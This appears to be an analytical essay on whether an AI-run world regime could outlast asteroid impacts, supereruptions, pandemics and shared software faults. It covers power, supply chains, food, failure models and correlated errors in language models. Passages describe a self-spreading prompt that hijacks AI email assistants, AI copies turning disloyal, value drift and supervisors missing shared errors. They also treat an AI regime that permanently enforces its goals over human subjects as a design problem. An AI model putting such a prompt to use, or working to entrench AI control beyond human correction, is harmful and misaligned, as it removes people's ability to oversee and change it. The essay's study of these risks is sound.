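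The cold lasted longer than the darkness, and *Chicxulub asteroid impact created 2-year cloud of dust* reports that the first five to eight years were the most severe. As evidence of a long fallout, Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where several of the researchers work, points to a clay layer in the crater that took an estimated 20 years to settle and is rich in iridium, a metal common in asteroids. After such an impact, solar panels would produce almost nothing for nearly two years, and perhaps too little to rely on for several more.

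The depth of the cold is less certain. In earlier simulations listed by Rodiouchkina and colleagues, the cooling from sulphur ranges from 2 °C to 30 °C. They also combined their own sulphur measurements from one site with published ones from four others, and estimated that the impact released about 67 billion tonnes of sulphur, a fifth of the amount in Senel's simulation. This newer estimate, which Senel co-authored, implies a milder first few years, though all five sites are in North America and may not represent the whole planet. Less sulphur would not shorten the darkness much, because dust caused most of it.

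*Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* instead attributes the cooling to soot from the rocks that the asteroid hit. If so, the severity of an impact winter depends on where the asteroid lands.

A regime is much more likely to face an asteroid smaller than the kilometre-wide ones that hit about every 600,000 years. *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions* simulates impacts by asteroids 465 to 739 metres wide. In the worst case, the world cooled by up to 4 °C, rainfall fell by 15% and plant growth on land fell by 36%, with effects lasting more than four years. Farming would suffer badly, but some sunlight would still reach the ground.

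An asteroid impact during an ice age could cause cold that outlasts any stockpile. In *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth*, Fu, Abbot and colleagues (2024) simulated a release of 200 billion tonnes of sulphur dioxide. When the simulation began in the pre-industrial climate, sea ice spread for about a decade and then retreated. When it began in the coldest part of the last ice age, when the oceans held less heat, ice covered 97% of the planet by the ninth year. Past episodes of near-global ice cover, known as Snowball Earth, lasted millions of years.

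Rodiouchkina's 67 billion tonnes of sulphur would make only about 134 billion tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and nobody has found exactly how much would freeze the oceans. The danger is small in any case. Fu and colleagues estimate that an object over 5 km wide hits about every 40 million years, and that about 13% of the Earth's surface has rock that would cause marked cooling if hit. Even if the Earth stayed at its coldest for a million years, the chance of such an impact in that time would be about 1 in 300. A regime that prevented ice ages by controlling carbon dioxide would nearly remove the danger of the oceans freezing.

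### Why estimates for supereruptions differ

The sulphate droplets that an eruption leaves in the stratosphere cool the surface by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat leaving the Earth, according to State of the Planet (2024). Small droplets reflect much more sunlight for their weight than large ones. A bigger eruption supplies more sulphur, but its droplets also collide and grow.

McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues (2024), in *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions*, found that disagreement about this growth explains most of the disagreement about cooling. They used the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo as a baseline. It put about 18 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the average droplet radius peaked at about 0.55 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). For an eruption that releases *M* million tonnes, they estimated the peak radius as

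*R* = 0.55 × (*M*/18)^*k*.

If all the extra sulphur forms new droplets of the same size, *k* is 0. If the number of droplets stays the same, each droplet's volume grows in proportion to *M*, so its radius grows with the cube root of *M* and *k* is 1/3. The true value of *k* must lie between 0 and 1/3.

For a release of 2,000 million tonnes, a common assumption for Toba, the formula gives a radius of 0.55 micrometres when *k* is 0, 1.8 when *k* is 1/4 and 2.6 when *k* is 1/3. The reflecting and trapping effects cancel at about 2 micrometres, so in McGraw's simulations the same eruption could cause anything from 11 °C of cooling to 2 °C of warming. Earlier models of Toba-sized eruptions gave between 2 °C and more than 8 °C of cooling. McGraw and colleagues could closely reproduce those results from the sulphur mass and droplet size together, but not from the mass alone.

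To narrow the range, the researchers turned to the Samalas eruption of 1257. Tree rings show that northern lands cooled by only about 1 °C in the summers that followed, which fits large droplets. Extrapolating from Pinatubo and Samalas, they concluded that volcanic cooling is unlikely to exceed 1.5 °C however much sulphur an eruption releases, and highly unlikely to exceed 5 °C. The cooling would last only a few years. Archaeological sites in India and South Africa, where people kept living through the Toba eruption, are at least consistent with this.

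The conclusion depends on large droplets staying in the air long enough to affect the climate. Large droplets fall faster than small ones, but McGraw's main simulations didn't account for this. None of the models that simulate droplet growth produced droplets as large as 2 micrometres either, so the warming is doubtful. Luis Millán, a NASA scientist who wasn't involved, told Younger, a NASA science writer, that researchers now need to compare the models comprehensively.

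This uncertainty wouldn't average out over the roughly 59 supereruptions the regime would face. If droplet growth limits the cooling, it does so in nearly every eruption, and most would bring a few years of poor harvests and cover a region in ash. If it doesn't, severe volcanic winters could come every few tens of thousands of years. A prudent government would prepare for the severe case until it had measured the droplets from a very large eruption.

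### How much power the machines would need

Finnveden and colleagues argue that dust hiding the Sun kills plants and then the animals that eat them, but that AI systems don't depend on either. They write that an AI civilization could "easily survive" on nuclear power or on enough stored electrical or chemical energy to last several years.

The arithmetic largely supports them. A site that draws one gigawatt, enough for hundreds of thousands of today's AI processors, uses about 44 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in five years, or 43,800 hours. A tonne of enriched uranium in an ordinary reactor gives off about 1.2 TWh of heat, and the turbines turn a third of that, 0.4 TWh, into electricity. The site therefore needs about 110 tonnes of enriched uranium for the five years.

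| Store | Amount needed for 44 TWh of electricity | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor fuel | About 110 tonnes | About 12 cubic metres |
| Diesel | About 9 million tonnes | A tenth of the capacity of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, by volume |
| Coal | About 16 million tonnes | A heap 10 metres high covering 2 square kilometres |
| Lithium-ion batteries | About 175 million tonnes | Over 40 times the world's battery demand in 2024 |

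The diesel and coal figures assume that generators turn 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. Stored electricity is the weak part of Finnveden's answer because batteries are impractical for this purpose. Diesel could power one site but not a whole economy. Uranium is so compact that a regime could store decades of fuel in a single building, and unused fuel keeps for a long time. If the Sun stayed too dim for 15 years, the same site would need about 330 tonnes of uranium or 28 million tonnes of diesel.

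A reactor needs more than a stock of fuel to keep running. Most reactors stop every 18 months to two years for refuelling, which today takes hundreds of workers, so the regime would need robots that could do the work. The plant would also need cooling water from a source that didn't freeze. Most reactors also rely on the grid. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, the Spanish reactors that were running shut down automatically, and diesel generators powered their cooling. The regime would have to build reactors that could run safely without a grid, and test them under those conditions.

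The regime could instead cut its consumption. Running at 10 megawatts for five years would take about a tonne of uranium, or 92,000 tonnes of diesel, roughly one tanker load. It could run some AI systems on that power and keep the others off until the sky cleared. But a regime survives only while it enforces its goals, and one that kept most of its systems off for five years would leave its subjects unsupervised at the worst time.

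### Could the industry repair itself?

Finnveden and colleagues also assume that an AI civilization "would not need to rely on humans for anything". Much of their argument depends on this, because machines wear out and need repair even with unlimited power.

Spare parts can cover a few years. If a tenth of the processors failed every year, which is only a rough guess, a site that made no new ones would need spares equal to half its original stock to keep the same number running through a five-year winter, and one and a half times that stock for a 15-year winter. A century would take ten times the original stock, and some of the spares would decay in storage. The regime could therefore get through the winter on stored spares, but it would then need working factories again.

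Today's computing industry depends on a small number of suppliers:

| Need | Where it comes from | Recent trouble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large transformers for the grid | A few manufacturers, mostly working to order | Waits of more than two years in 2025 |
| Advanced processors | About 90% from the Taiwanese company TSMC | Very few alternatives |
| Machines that print those processors | Only the Dutch company ASML, which relies on thousands of suppliers | No substitute |
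| Memory chips | Three companies make most of them | A shortage that began in late 2025 and ran into 2026 |
| Very pure quartz, used in making silicon crystals | Mostly mines at Spruce Pine in North Carolina | Hurricane Helene closed the mines in September 2024 |
| Rare-earth metals | China refines about 90% | Chinese export controls stopped some car production lines in 2025 |

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in August 2025 that the US supply of large power transformers would fall 30% short of demand that year. High demand, storms and trade disputes caused most of these shortages, so they are a poor guide to what an asteroid would do. But they indicate how few places make some essential goods. A state that had controlled the whole world for centuries could have spread production across more places, if it had been willing to pay for factories it didn't need in ordinary years.

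Cold would help cool the computers. Volcanic ash would be a bigger problem. Wet ash conducts electricity and can short-circuit power lines. Ash also clogs air filters and grounds aircraft, which manufacturers usually use to ship chips. In 2010 a modest eruption in Iceland closed most of Europe's airspace for six days. Some chip plants are also close to dangerous volcanoes. TSMC's first Japanese factory, which opened in 2024, is within about 30 km of Mount Aso. An eruption there nearly 90,000 years ago sent flows of hot ash across much of the island of Kyushu.

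Nobody knows how small an industrial base could be and still make everything it needs. The novelist Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that maintaining the technology of the day took at least 100 million people. The number is so high partly because people need years to learn a trade and can master only a few. Copies of a trained AI system could share every skill, so a machine economy could manage with far fewer workers. It would still need mines, furnaces and chemical plants, and machines to repair them.

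Engineers have studied how small a factory in space could be. A 1980 NASA study described a lunar factory that would start with about 100 tonnes of equipment and build a copy of itself within a year. It would make 90 to 96% of its own parts, by mass, and import the rest, mainly computer chips. In 2013, Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed starting a lunar industry with as little as 12 tonnes of equipment. The industry would grow more capable over about 20 years, but its first generations of machines would also depend on supplies from Earth. In both designs, the parts that are hardest to make locally are the ones an AI regime would need most.

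A regime could make chips more easily if it accepted worse ones, like those of the early 2000s, which were made with simpler equipment and less demanding materials. Such chips would probably need tens of times more energy for the same work, so a one-gigawatt site would need tens of gigawatts or run far more slowly. With enough uranium, a slow but self-sufficient government might be safer than a fast one that depended on a single factory.

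The regime would also have time to test whether it was self-sufficient. It could cut one region off from the rest of the world for 50 years and see whether the region could replace every part of its own industry, from mines to processors. If the region failed, the rest of the world could rescue it and fix what was missing. Without such a trial, the regime would be relying on a list of parts that might be incomplete, as the Fogbank engineers' records were. Several regions that had each passed the test would protect the regime much better than one, unless they shared a fault.

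### Regimes that need people

Two regimes with the same computers could face very different problems. One might run entirely on machines and have a goal that people don't have to share or help with, such as keeping a religious text safe or preventing anyone from building nuclear weapons. It could survive the darkness with reactors, spare parts and robots. A regime that employs ten million people in its mines and power stations, or whose constitution promises to protect everyone, could fail even if its computers kept running perfectly.

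Even the first regime would end if all its subjects starved, so it would have to keep a small population alive. The second regime would have to feed its whole workforce, or the whole world.

An adult needs about 2,100 kilocalories a day, or roughly 0.6 kg of grain. If the workers and their families numbered ten million, feeding them for two years would take about 4.4 million tonnes, about 0.5% of today's reserves. Feeding all 8.2 billion people for two years would take about 3.6 billion tonnes, more than a year's grain harvest. The world's grain stocks are 800 to 900 million tonnes, which would feed everyone for less than six months even if none went to animals.

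A world government could build up the larger reserve over many years. If sealed grain kept for 20 years, the government would have to replace about 180 million tonnes a year, or some 6% of the harvest, and could feed the old grain to animals. But two years of food wouldn't last through a 15-year dust cloud, because crops would still grow poorly in the cold after the light returned.

In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce argued against relying on stored food. They thought that storing five years' worth would cost trillions of dollars and raise food prices, leaving more poor people hungry now. They looked instead for food that doesn't need sunlight. Cold and darkness would kill vast numbers of trees, and people could grow mushrooms on the wood or use enzymes to turn it into sugar. Cattle can digest leaves and other plant matter that people can't.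 Factories could also grow bacteria on natural gas or hydrogen and dry them into a protein-rich powder.

Much of this technology is old. Germany made edible fat from coal during the Second World War. Scaling it up to feed billions of people within a few months would be new. *Potential of microbial protein from hydrogen for preventing mass starvation in catastrophic scenarios* (García Martínez et al., 2021) estimates that, even with round-the-clock construction, hydrogen-eating bacteria could supply only 3 to 10% of the world's protein needs by the end of the first year. The paper concludes that production of other sunless foods could grow faster, although bacterial protein is of better quality than most.

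Because grain reserves run out in about six months and the darkness lasts almost two years, a regime would have to build many of the factories beforehand. It could run them in ordinary times to make animal feed, so that they wouldn't sit unused and deteriorate, as an asteroid defence would.

Making these foods also takes power that the computers need. An adult's daily food contains about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of energy. Factories that use electricity to make hydrogen and feed it to bacteria could, optimistically, turn a fifth of that electricity into food energy, so one gigawatt would feed about two million people. Growing crops under lamps might turn only 2% of the electricity into food, so the same gigawatt would feed about 200,000. Feeding everyone on bacteria would take around 4 terawatts, more than the average output of all the world's power stations, so much of the energy would have to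 come directly from wood, coal and gas.

After a supereruption or the impact of a half-kilometre asteroid, plants would still get some light, so cheaper methods would work. Farmers could plant hardier crops closer to the equator and cover fields with simple greenhouses. Jehn and colleagues, in *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (2024), estimated that seaweed farms could expand within 9 to 14 months to supply the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand, some of it as animal feed and fuel. Rain could matter as much as temperature. Raiter, McGraw and Polvani (2025) cite recent work suggesting that even the largest eruptions in recorded history severely disrupted rainfall only in limited areas. In that case, a world government could send food from the places the eruption had spared.

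A regime that kept its own machines powered but let the public grid fail could make the famine worse. Moersdorf and colleagues, in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), estimated how harvests would change if the world lost its electrical infrastructure, even with normal sunlight. Farms would soon run short of fuel, pesticides and fertiliser. Yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by 15 to 37%, depending on the crop, in the first year, while stocks lasted, and by 35 to 48% once they ran out. Parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose less because they use fewer of these supplies.

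Moersdorf's figures come from a statistical model of how today's yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides and machinery, so they can't show how well farmers would improvise. They also leave out the effects of cold. If an eruption cut harvests by a fifth and the loss of infrastructure cut what was left by 40%, less than half the usual harvest would remain. A regime that needed its people would have to repair fertiliser plants as urgently as data centres, and some of the people who knew how to run them might already be dead. Hungry subjects might also rebel, as hungry people often have.

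### Impacts larger than Chicxulub

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough object could melt the Earth's surface, in which case stored fuel wouldn't help. But they say impacts much larger than Chicxulub are much rarer.

An asteroid 10 km wide arriving at 20 km per second carries about 3 × 10²³ joules. If a tenth of that spread evenly round the world as heat, it could boil away a layer of water about 2 cm deep. At the same speed, an object 100 km wide would carry a thousand times as much energy, because energy grows with the cube of width, and would boil away more than 20 metres. Sleep and colleagues calculated in 1989 that boiling the oceans dry would take an object about 440 km wide. The heat from much smaller objects would destroy power stations and factories and kill anyone outside a deep shelter, anywhere on Earth's surface.

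A vault buried deep enough could last for a while, because heat takes about 300 years to travel 100 metres through rock. It could protect the regime's files and perhaps a small factory designed to rebuild the rest. The factory would have to start with whatever was in the vault, on a surface without roads or working mines. It would need a complete set of spare chips, since it probably couldn't make its own for decades. No human subjects would be left unless the vault also held people and enough food to last until the surface was habitable again.

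The largest known impact crater, at Vredefort in South Africa, was made about 2 billion years ago by an object probably 20 to 25 km wide. If impacts of that size come once in 2 billion years, the chance of one in the next million years is about 1 in 2,000. Erosion has destroyed most old craters, so the true rate could be several times higher. No known asteroid that crosses the Earth's orbit is close to 100 km wide, though a few comets are.

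## Could disease, or a fault shared by every copy of the AI, end the regime?

Disease couldn't end a regime that machines could run without people, but it could still kill human rulers, staff or subjects. A fault in the AI is the greater danger, and keeping more copies doesn't help if they all have the same fault.

### Pandemics and the people a regime still needs

Finnveden and colleagues argue that pandemics are no threat to the regime because AI has no body to infect and an AI civilization wouldn't rely on humans for anything. They also expect future medicine to make outbreaks much easier to control. If they're right, the 2,000 or so pandemics a regime might face in a million years would mostly be a medical problem.

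The argument is weaker if humans hold the highest office. Finnveden and colleagues cite Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, in which abolishing ageing would have kept the average dictator in power only four years longer. This suggests that most dictators lose power for other reasons, such as coups. But if a regime had ruled out coups and invasions, its leaders' deaths would make up much of the remaining risk.

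Disease can also kill a ruler and the likely successors in the same week, because they can infect one another when they meet. By early March 2020, 23 of the 290 members of Iran's parliament had caught COVID-19. A regime could keep its successors apart, or give the final say to an AI system or a brain emulation, which can't fall ill.

The regime would be vulnerable to disease while machines were still taking over from human staff. Suppose it depends on 1,000 specialised jobs, five people can do each one, and 30% of these people are sick or dead at the peak of an epidemic. The chance that all five people for a given job are sick or dead is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 1,000 jobs is 91%. Colleagues who share a control room also infect each other, so the real chance could be higher. In spring 2020, New York's grid operator had 37 control-room staff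 live on site for weeks to keep them healthy. If a serious pandemic occurs every 500 years on average, the chance of one during a 30-year transition is about 6%.

The third exception is crops, since a regime that needs people also needs plants. In 1970 most American maize carried the same genetic trait, which saved seed companies from removing the plants' tassels by hand. A fungus that attacked plants with that trait destroyed about 15% of the national harvest. Farms hundreds of miles apart lost crops at the same time because they had planted the same thing. Growers recovered quickly because seed companies still had older varieties to go back to.

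### What AI can already do about outbreaks

AI already helps health agencies notice outbreaks. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a system called EIOS that scans thousands of public sources a day for signs of disease. WAM's *WHO Pandemic Hub sets ambitious goal to detect new outbreaks* (2026) reports that more than 125 countries use it, and that the WHO wants every country to be able to detect a new threat within 24 hours by 2030. The number of users doesn't measure how much earlier the system finds outbreaks. The Brussels Times' *Advanced data tools promise faster response to public health risks* (2026) reports that the European Union's disease agency was still discussing how to use AI for early detection in May 2026.

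TechRadar's *How can AI help stop the next global disease outbreak* makes a stronger claim, that symptoms health workers in Zambia entered in an app pointed to a cholera outbreak months before any confirmed diagnosis. The claim needs independent confirmation, because a senior health official in Abu Dhabi wrote the article and the company behind the app won a competition that Abu Dhabi helped to launch.

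Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, acting two weeks sooner means facing an outbreak about 25 times smaller. But detection helps only if someone acts on it. Automated systems flagged the pneumonia cases in Wuhan at the end of December 2019, but most governments waited until March to impose strict measures. A world regime with loyal AI police could impose a quarantine within hours, and its machines could keep the power on and deliver food while people stayed at home.

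AI can also help vaccine makers stay ahead of a virus as it changes. Researchers at Harvard and Oxford built EVEscape, which predicts the mutations most likely to help a virus evade immunity. Technology Networks' *Could AI Help Predict the Next Pandemic?* reports that it anticipated variants of the COVID-19 virus as accurately as large-scale laboratory scans. Such predictions would do less to speed up the first vaccine against a new virus, because design is already quick. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorise it until December. Human trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of that time.

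### How copies protect a regime

Suppose a regime keeps everything it needs at each of *n* sites, and each site has a chance *p* of being destroyed in a given year. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all of them in the same year is *pⁿ*. With five sites and a 1% chance for each, that is 1 in 10 billion a year, or 1 in 10,000 over a million years.

This calculation assumes that the regime restores every lost site before the next year begins. If it never rebuilt, it would lose all five sites after about 228 years on average, and even with 50 sites it would lose them all after about 450, so repair matters more than the number of copies.

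The regime's survival also depends on which sites it loses. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, point out that two systems with the same number of failed parts can have very different remaining lifetimes, depending on which parts have failed. Losing two data centres might hardly matter, but losing the only two chip factories could leave the regime unable to rebuild anything else.

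The greater weakness is the assumption of independence. Engineers call the loss of several copies through one shared cause a common-cause failure. The simplest way to estimate it is the beta-factor model, which the handbook of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes. A fraction *β* of each site's failures is assumed to come from causes that destroy every site at once, and the rest strike one site at a time. The yearly chance of losing everything is then about

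((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ + *βp*.

Adding sites rapidly shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second, which doesn't contain *n*. The table uses illustrative values of *p* = 1% and *β* = 1%, not estimates for any real regime.

| Number of sites | Yearly chance of losing all, if failures are independent | Yearly chance if 1% of failures are shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 5,000 |
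| 3 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 billion billion | About 1 in 10,000 |

If 1% of site failures come from a cause shared by all five sites, total loss is about a million times more likely than if the sites failed independently. The regime should then expect about 100 total losses in a million years instead of almost none. For a 90% chance of avoiding total loss over that time, no more than about 1 in 95,000 site failures could come from a shared cause.

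Engineers do encounter values of *β* around 1%. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), course notes on data centres and other systems, uses 1% in its worked example. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital controls in nuclear plants, grades eight features of a system to estimate *β*. The worst grades give 30% and the best give 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, we would expect the regime to suffer ten total losses in a million years.

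Sites on different continents should be less likely to fail together than pumps in one building, so these figures may be too pessimistic. The model also overstates the risk by assuming that a shared cause always destroys every copy, when a real one might destroy three out of five. The NRC's handbook recommends the model mainly where data are scarce or a simple approach will do, and American nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models.

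### Which natural events reach every copy

A better approach for natural disasters is to list the shared causes and ask how each would reach the sites.

| Event | Reach | Could it disable every site at once? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earthquake, flood, hurricane | One region | No, if the sites are far apart |
| Impact of a 140-metre asteroid | Mostly one region | No, if the sites are far apart |
| Extreme solar storm | Power grids and satellites across the world | Yes, if the sites depend on the grid |
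| Supereruption | Ash over one region, perhaps cold everywhere | Only through shortages of power, parts or staff |
| Impact of a 10 km asteroid | Darkness and cold everywhere | Yes, if the sites lack stored fuel and spares |
| Pandemic | People everywhere | Only if the sites need human staff |

Solar storms are the most worrying shared cause because they are fairly frequent. If extreme storms come every 1,000 to 2,000 years and a single storm could disable every site, total losses would be 5 to 10 times more common than in the illustration above.

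A solar storm does most of its damage through long power lines. Sudden changes in the Earth's magnetic field drive currents through the lines, and these can overheat transformers. In March 1989 a much weaker storm shut down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without power for nine hours. A site with its own reactor and no long lines would be far less exposed. The cloud of charged gas that causes these currents takes more than half a day to arrive, which leaves time to disconnect transformers. A regime could therefore design its sites to remove most of the risk that a solar storm would disable them all at once, though nobody has seen how modern equipment would perform in the strongest storms.

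The course notes rate a design flaw shared by all the components as very hard to anticipate and to mitigate, and such flaws usually give no warning. A natural disaster could expose a previously harmless flaw. All the copies would face their first supereruption in the same month, and if they all mishandled it in the same way, the distance between them wouldn't help.

### Epidemics of software

Computer viruses are the obvious machine equivalent of disease. Because people write them, Finnveden and colleagues count them as attacks, and the regime would stop these by preventing anyone from building the viruses. They also consider whether a self-spreading fault could arise without anyone writing it, as biological viruses did.

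They think a regime could make this very improbable. Evolution needs variation, which in living things comes from mistakes in copying DNA or RNA. Error correction would prevent almost all such mistakes in software. AI systems would still differ somewhat because they had worked in different places and read different things. But the resets and supervision that guard against value drift would also limit these differences and help expose any bug that seemed to be copying itself.

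An outage of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, supports the argument about error correction. On 27 October 1980, the network stopped working for several hours after faulty hardware dropped bits from a status message, producing three versions of it. The network numbered its messages in a way that made each version look newer than one of the others, so every router kept passing all three on. The routers checked messages for errors in transit but not in memory, and better error checking would have prevented the outage.

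In the same case, restarting one router did no good, because its neighbours sent the messages straight back. Engineers had to patch routers across the network to ignore the messages. AI systems that shared notes, records or instructions would have the same problem, since a reset copy would read the same files as before.

Text can also spread and vary without any copying error. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a prompt that made AI email assistants copy it into the messages they sent, which then affected other assistants. They wrote the prompt deliberately, so it doesn't show that one could arise by accident. But AI systems constantly summarise and rephrase what they read. Over a million years, a phrase or line of argument that systems tended to pass on would become more common, and error correction wouldn't detect it, because every computer would be working correctly. Supervisors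 might catch it if they weren't prone to passing it on themselves.

### A flaw that every copy shares

A reader who commented on the paper raised this problem by imagining a civilization committed forever to producing as much happiness as possible. One of its AI systems finds a convincing but wrong argument for a way of making happiness that is twice as efficient. The argument exploits a weakness in reasoning that all the civilization's AI systems share, so they accept it and stop pursuing their original goal. The reader doubted that anyone could design a filter to catch such arguments, because the filter might have the same weakness.

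A commenter who defended the paper replied that the regime could be "unreasonably conservative". Most AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything resembling ethics or philosophy. The commenter thought this seemed a bad idea in itself. The reader pointed out that technology also raises philosophical questions, so it would be hard to keep the AI systems out of philosophy. The other suggestion was to repeat important reasoning under many different conditions and have many different people and AI systems review it. That works only if the reviewers make different mistakes.

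Resetting a copy to its tested state doesn't remove a flaw that was there from the start. Many computers that count time in 32 bits will run out of numbers on 19 January 2038. Any still unfixed will fail at the same second, wherever they are, and restoring their original software would restore the fault. Testing could catch such a flaw if somebody thought to test the right date.

### The CrowdStrike outage

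On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The update made the software read memory it shouldn't have, which crashed the computer. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking program had let the faulty file through. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft, and airlines, hospitals and banks around the world had to stop or cut back their work.

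Distance gave no protection because all the computers took updates from the same source. The unaffected computers were switched off during those 78 minutes or running another operating system, such as Apple's or Linux. Recovery was slow because many computers crashed before they could download a fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. It took about ten days to get 99% of them working again.

In an AI-run state, the machines that do the repairs might run the same software as the machines that crashed. The regime would need a reserve of machines, including repair robots, that received updates much later than the rest. Sending each update to a small group first would also help, as CrowdStrike began doing after its 2024 outage.

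If the regime updated every copy of the AI at once each week, it would do so about 52 million times in a million years. To have a 90% chance of avoiding a fatal update, it would have to keep the risk from each one below roughly 1 in 500 million.

### Do different AI systems make different mistakes?

Today's language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, offer some evidence about whether one AI can catch another's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% by chance) and 42% of the time on another (13% by chance). Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

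Some of this agreement may come from bad questions. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. The widely used question set behind both leaderboards has known errors, so this may well have happened, particularly with the best models. It is unlikely to explain all of the agreement, since researchers have found similar patterns in other tasks.

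In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, so the vote missed some correct answers that individual models had given.

Forecasting gives a similar result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different models. By the standard formula, *k* forecasters whose errors have correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so three such models are equivalent to about 1.2. The paper gives 1.3, which is actually the limit the formula approaches as the number of models grows, so even a thousand models with errors this correlated would be barely better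 than one.

Programming offers the closest test of keeping several designs. Engineers have long hoped that programs written separately from one specification would fail independently, so that a majority vote would hide any one program's errors. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s with 27 versions written by students, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a similar test with 12 language models and 224 programming problems. Combining five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain expected from independent failures, and the share fell below 30% when all the versions came from the same model.

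These findings matter for two of the safeguards that Finnveden and colleagues propose against value drift, majority votes and supervision. They recommend majority votes only for drift that is effectively random, and a vote can't correct an error that all the copies make. Supervision can also miss shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Models from the same company as the judge tended to gain the most. A supervisor that was a copy of the system it supervised would presumably be more lenient still.

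This evidence comes from systems far less capable than AGI, and answering a legal question wrongly is different from abandoning a goal. Nobody has measured whether failures of loyalty are shared in the same way. Still, a regime's copies would be identical on purpose, unlike today's models, which come from different companies and were never meant to be identical.

### Diversity or uniform loyalty

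The regime could protect itself against a shared fault by running several different designs of AI, but it would have to make each of them loyal. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a hidden fault that would make it turn against the regime, and that the faults are independent. With one design, there is a 1% chance that the whole state turns against the regime. With five equally powerful designs, the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to 4.9%, but the chance that a majority are disloyal falls to about 1 in 100,000.

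Diversity therefore makes a partial rebellion about five times more likely and a total one far less likely. Whether this makes the regime safer overall depends on whether four loyal designs could contain a disloyal one. They probably could if each design controlled a fifth of the army, but might not if the disloyal one ran all the power stations or could destroy the others before they noticed. The regime could reduce this danger by mixing the designs within every essential service, so that no design controlled a whole service.

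Finnveden and colleagues lean towards uniformity, at least for regimes with complicated goals. They worry that AI systems that each kept their own understanding of the goals would come to differ, perhaps enough to fight. They would prefer one central source to interpret the goals, with other systems checking only that everyone meant to follow that source. They accept that this creates a single point of failure, and suggest having several interpreters that settle their disagreements before anyone acts on them. Their main remaining uncertainty about security is whether a hack could cause worldwide trouble in a centralised world but not in a decentralised one.

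A regime could get part of the benefit of diversity without varying the copies' loyalties. It could run the same AI on different makes of chip, with different operating systems and power supplies, and keep some copies several versions behind. A failure like CrowdStrike's would then disable only some of the sites. This would mostly cost money, because the regime would have to maintain several supply chains and test every change on each kind of system.

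Different equipment can still fail together if it shares a part that is easy to overlook. In 1998 both the electric and the steam-driven versions of a backup cooling pump failed at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee, because they had the same weakness in the packing that sealed them. The NRC's handbook lists no similar failure across different types of pump between 2006 and 2020, which suggests that mixing designs usually prevents shared failures.

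A regime's AI systems would always share at least their goals if they were all loyal. Knight and Leveson's programmers and the models in Nogueira's study all worked from shared specifications, and earlier research traced some of the shared failures to ambiguous wording that different people misread in the same way. If the regime's founding instructions contained such an ambiguity, five loyal designs might well misread it together. The regime could look for these errors by giving the designs hard imaginary cases and studying where they disagreed, but this would miss any case where they all gave the same wrong answer.

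## Would settling other planets protect the regime or divide it?

A settlement on another planet could survive a disaster that destroyed every spare copy of the AI on Earth. It would also be harder to supervise and might break away. Over a million years, a natural disaster that severe is so unlikely that even a small risk of rebellion could outweigh the benefit of settling.

### Which dangers would require leaving the Earth

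Very large impacts are the main danger that copies on Earth can't protect against. An impact like the one that made the Vredefort crater has roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening in a million years, or perhaps a few times that. Impacts large enough to destroy deeply buried vaults are rarer still. A site on the Moon or Mars would survive both kinds.

The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but a million-year regime could ignore this. The Sun brightens by about 1% every 100 million years, so in a million years it will brighten by about 0.01%, a tenth of its ordinary variation over an 11-year sunspot cycle. Finnveden and colleagues cite predictions that all eukaryotic life, which includes animals, plants and fungi, will die out in 1 to 2 billion years, and that the Sun will swallow the Earth in 7 to 8 billion. In some models, most plants die in about 600 million years, because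 rocks on a warmer Earth absorb carbon dioxide faster and leave too little for photosynthesis. The Sun may never reach the Earth, since a dying star loses mass and its planets drift outwards.

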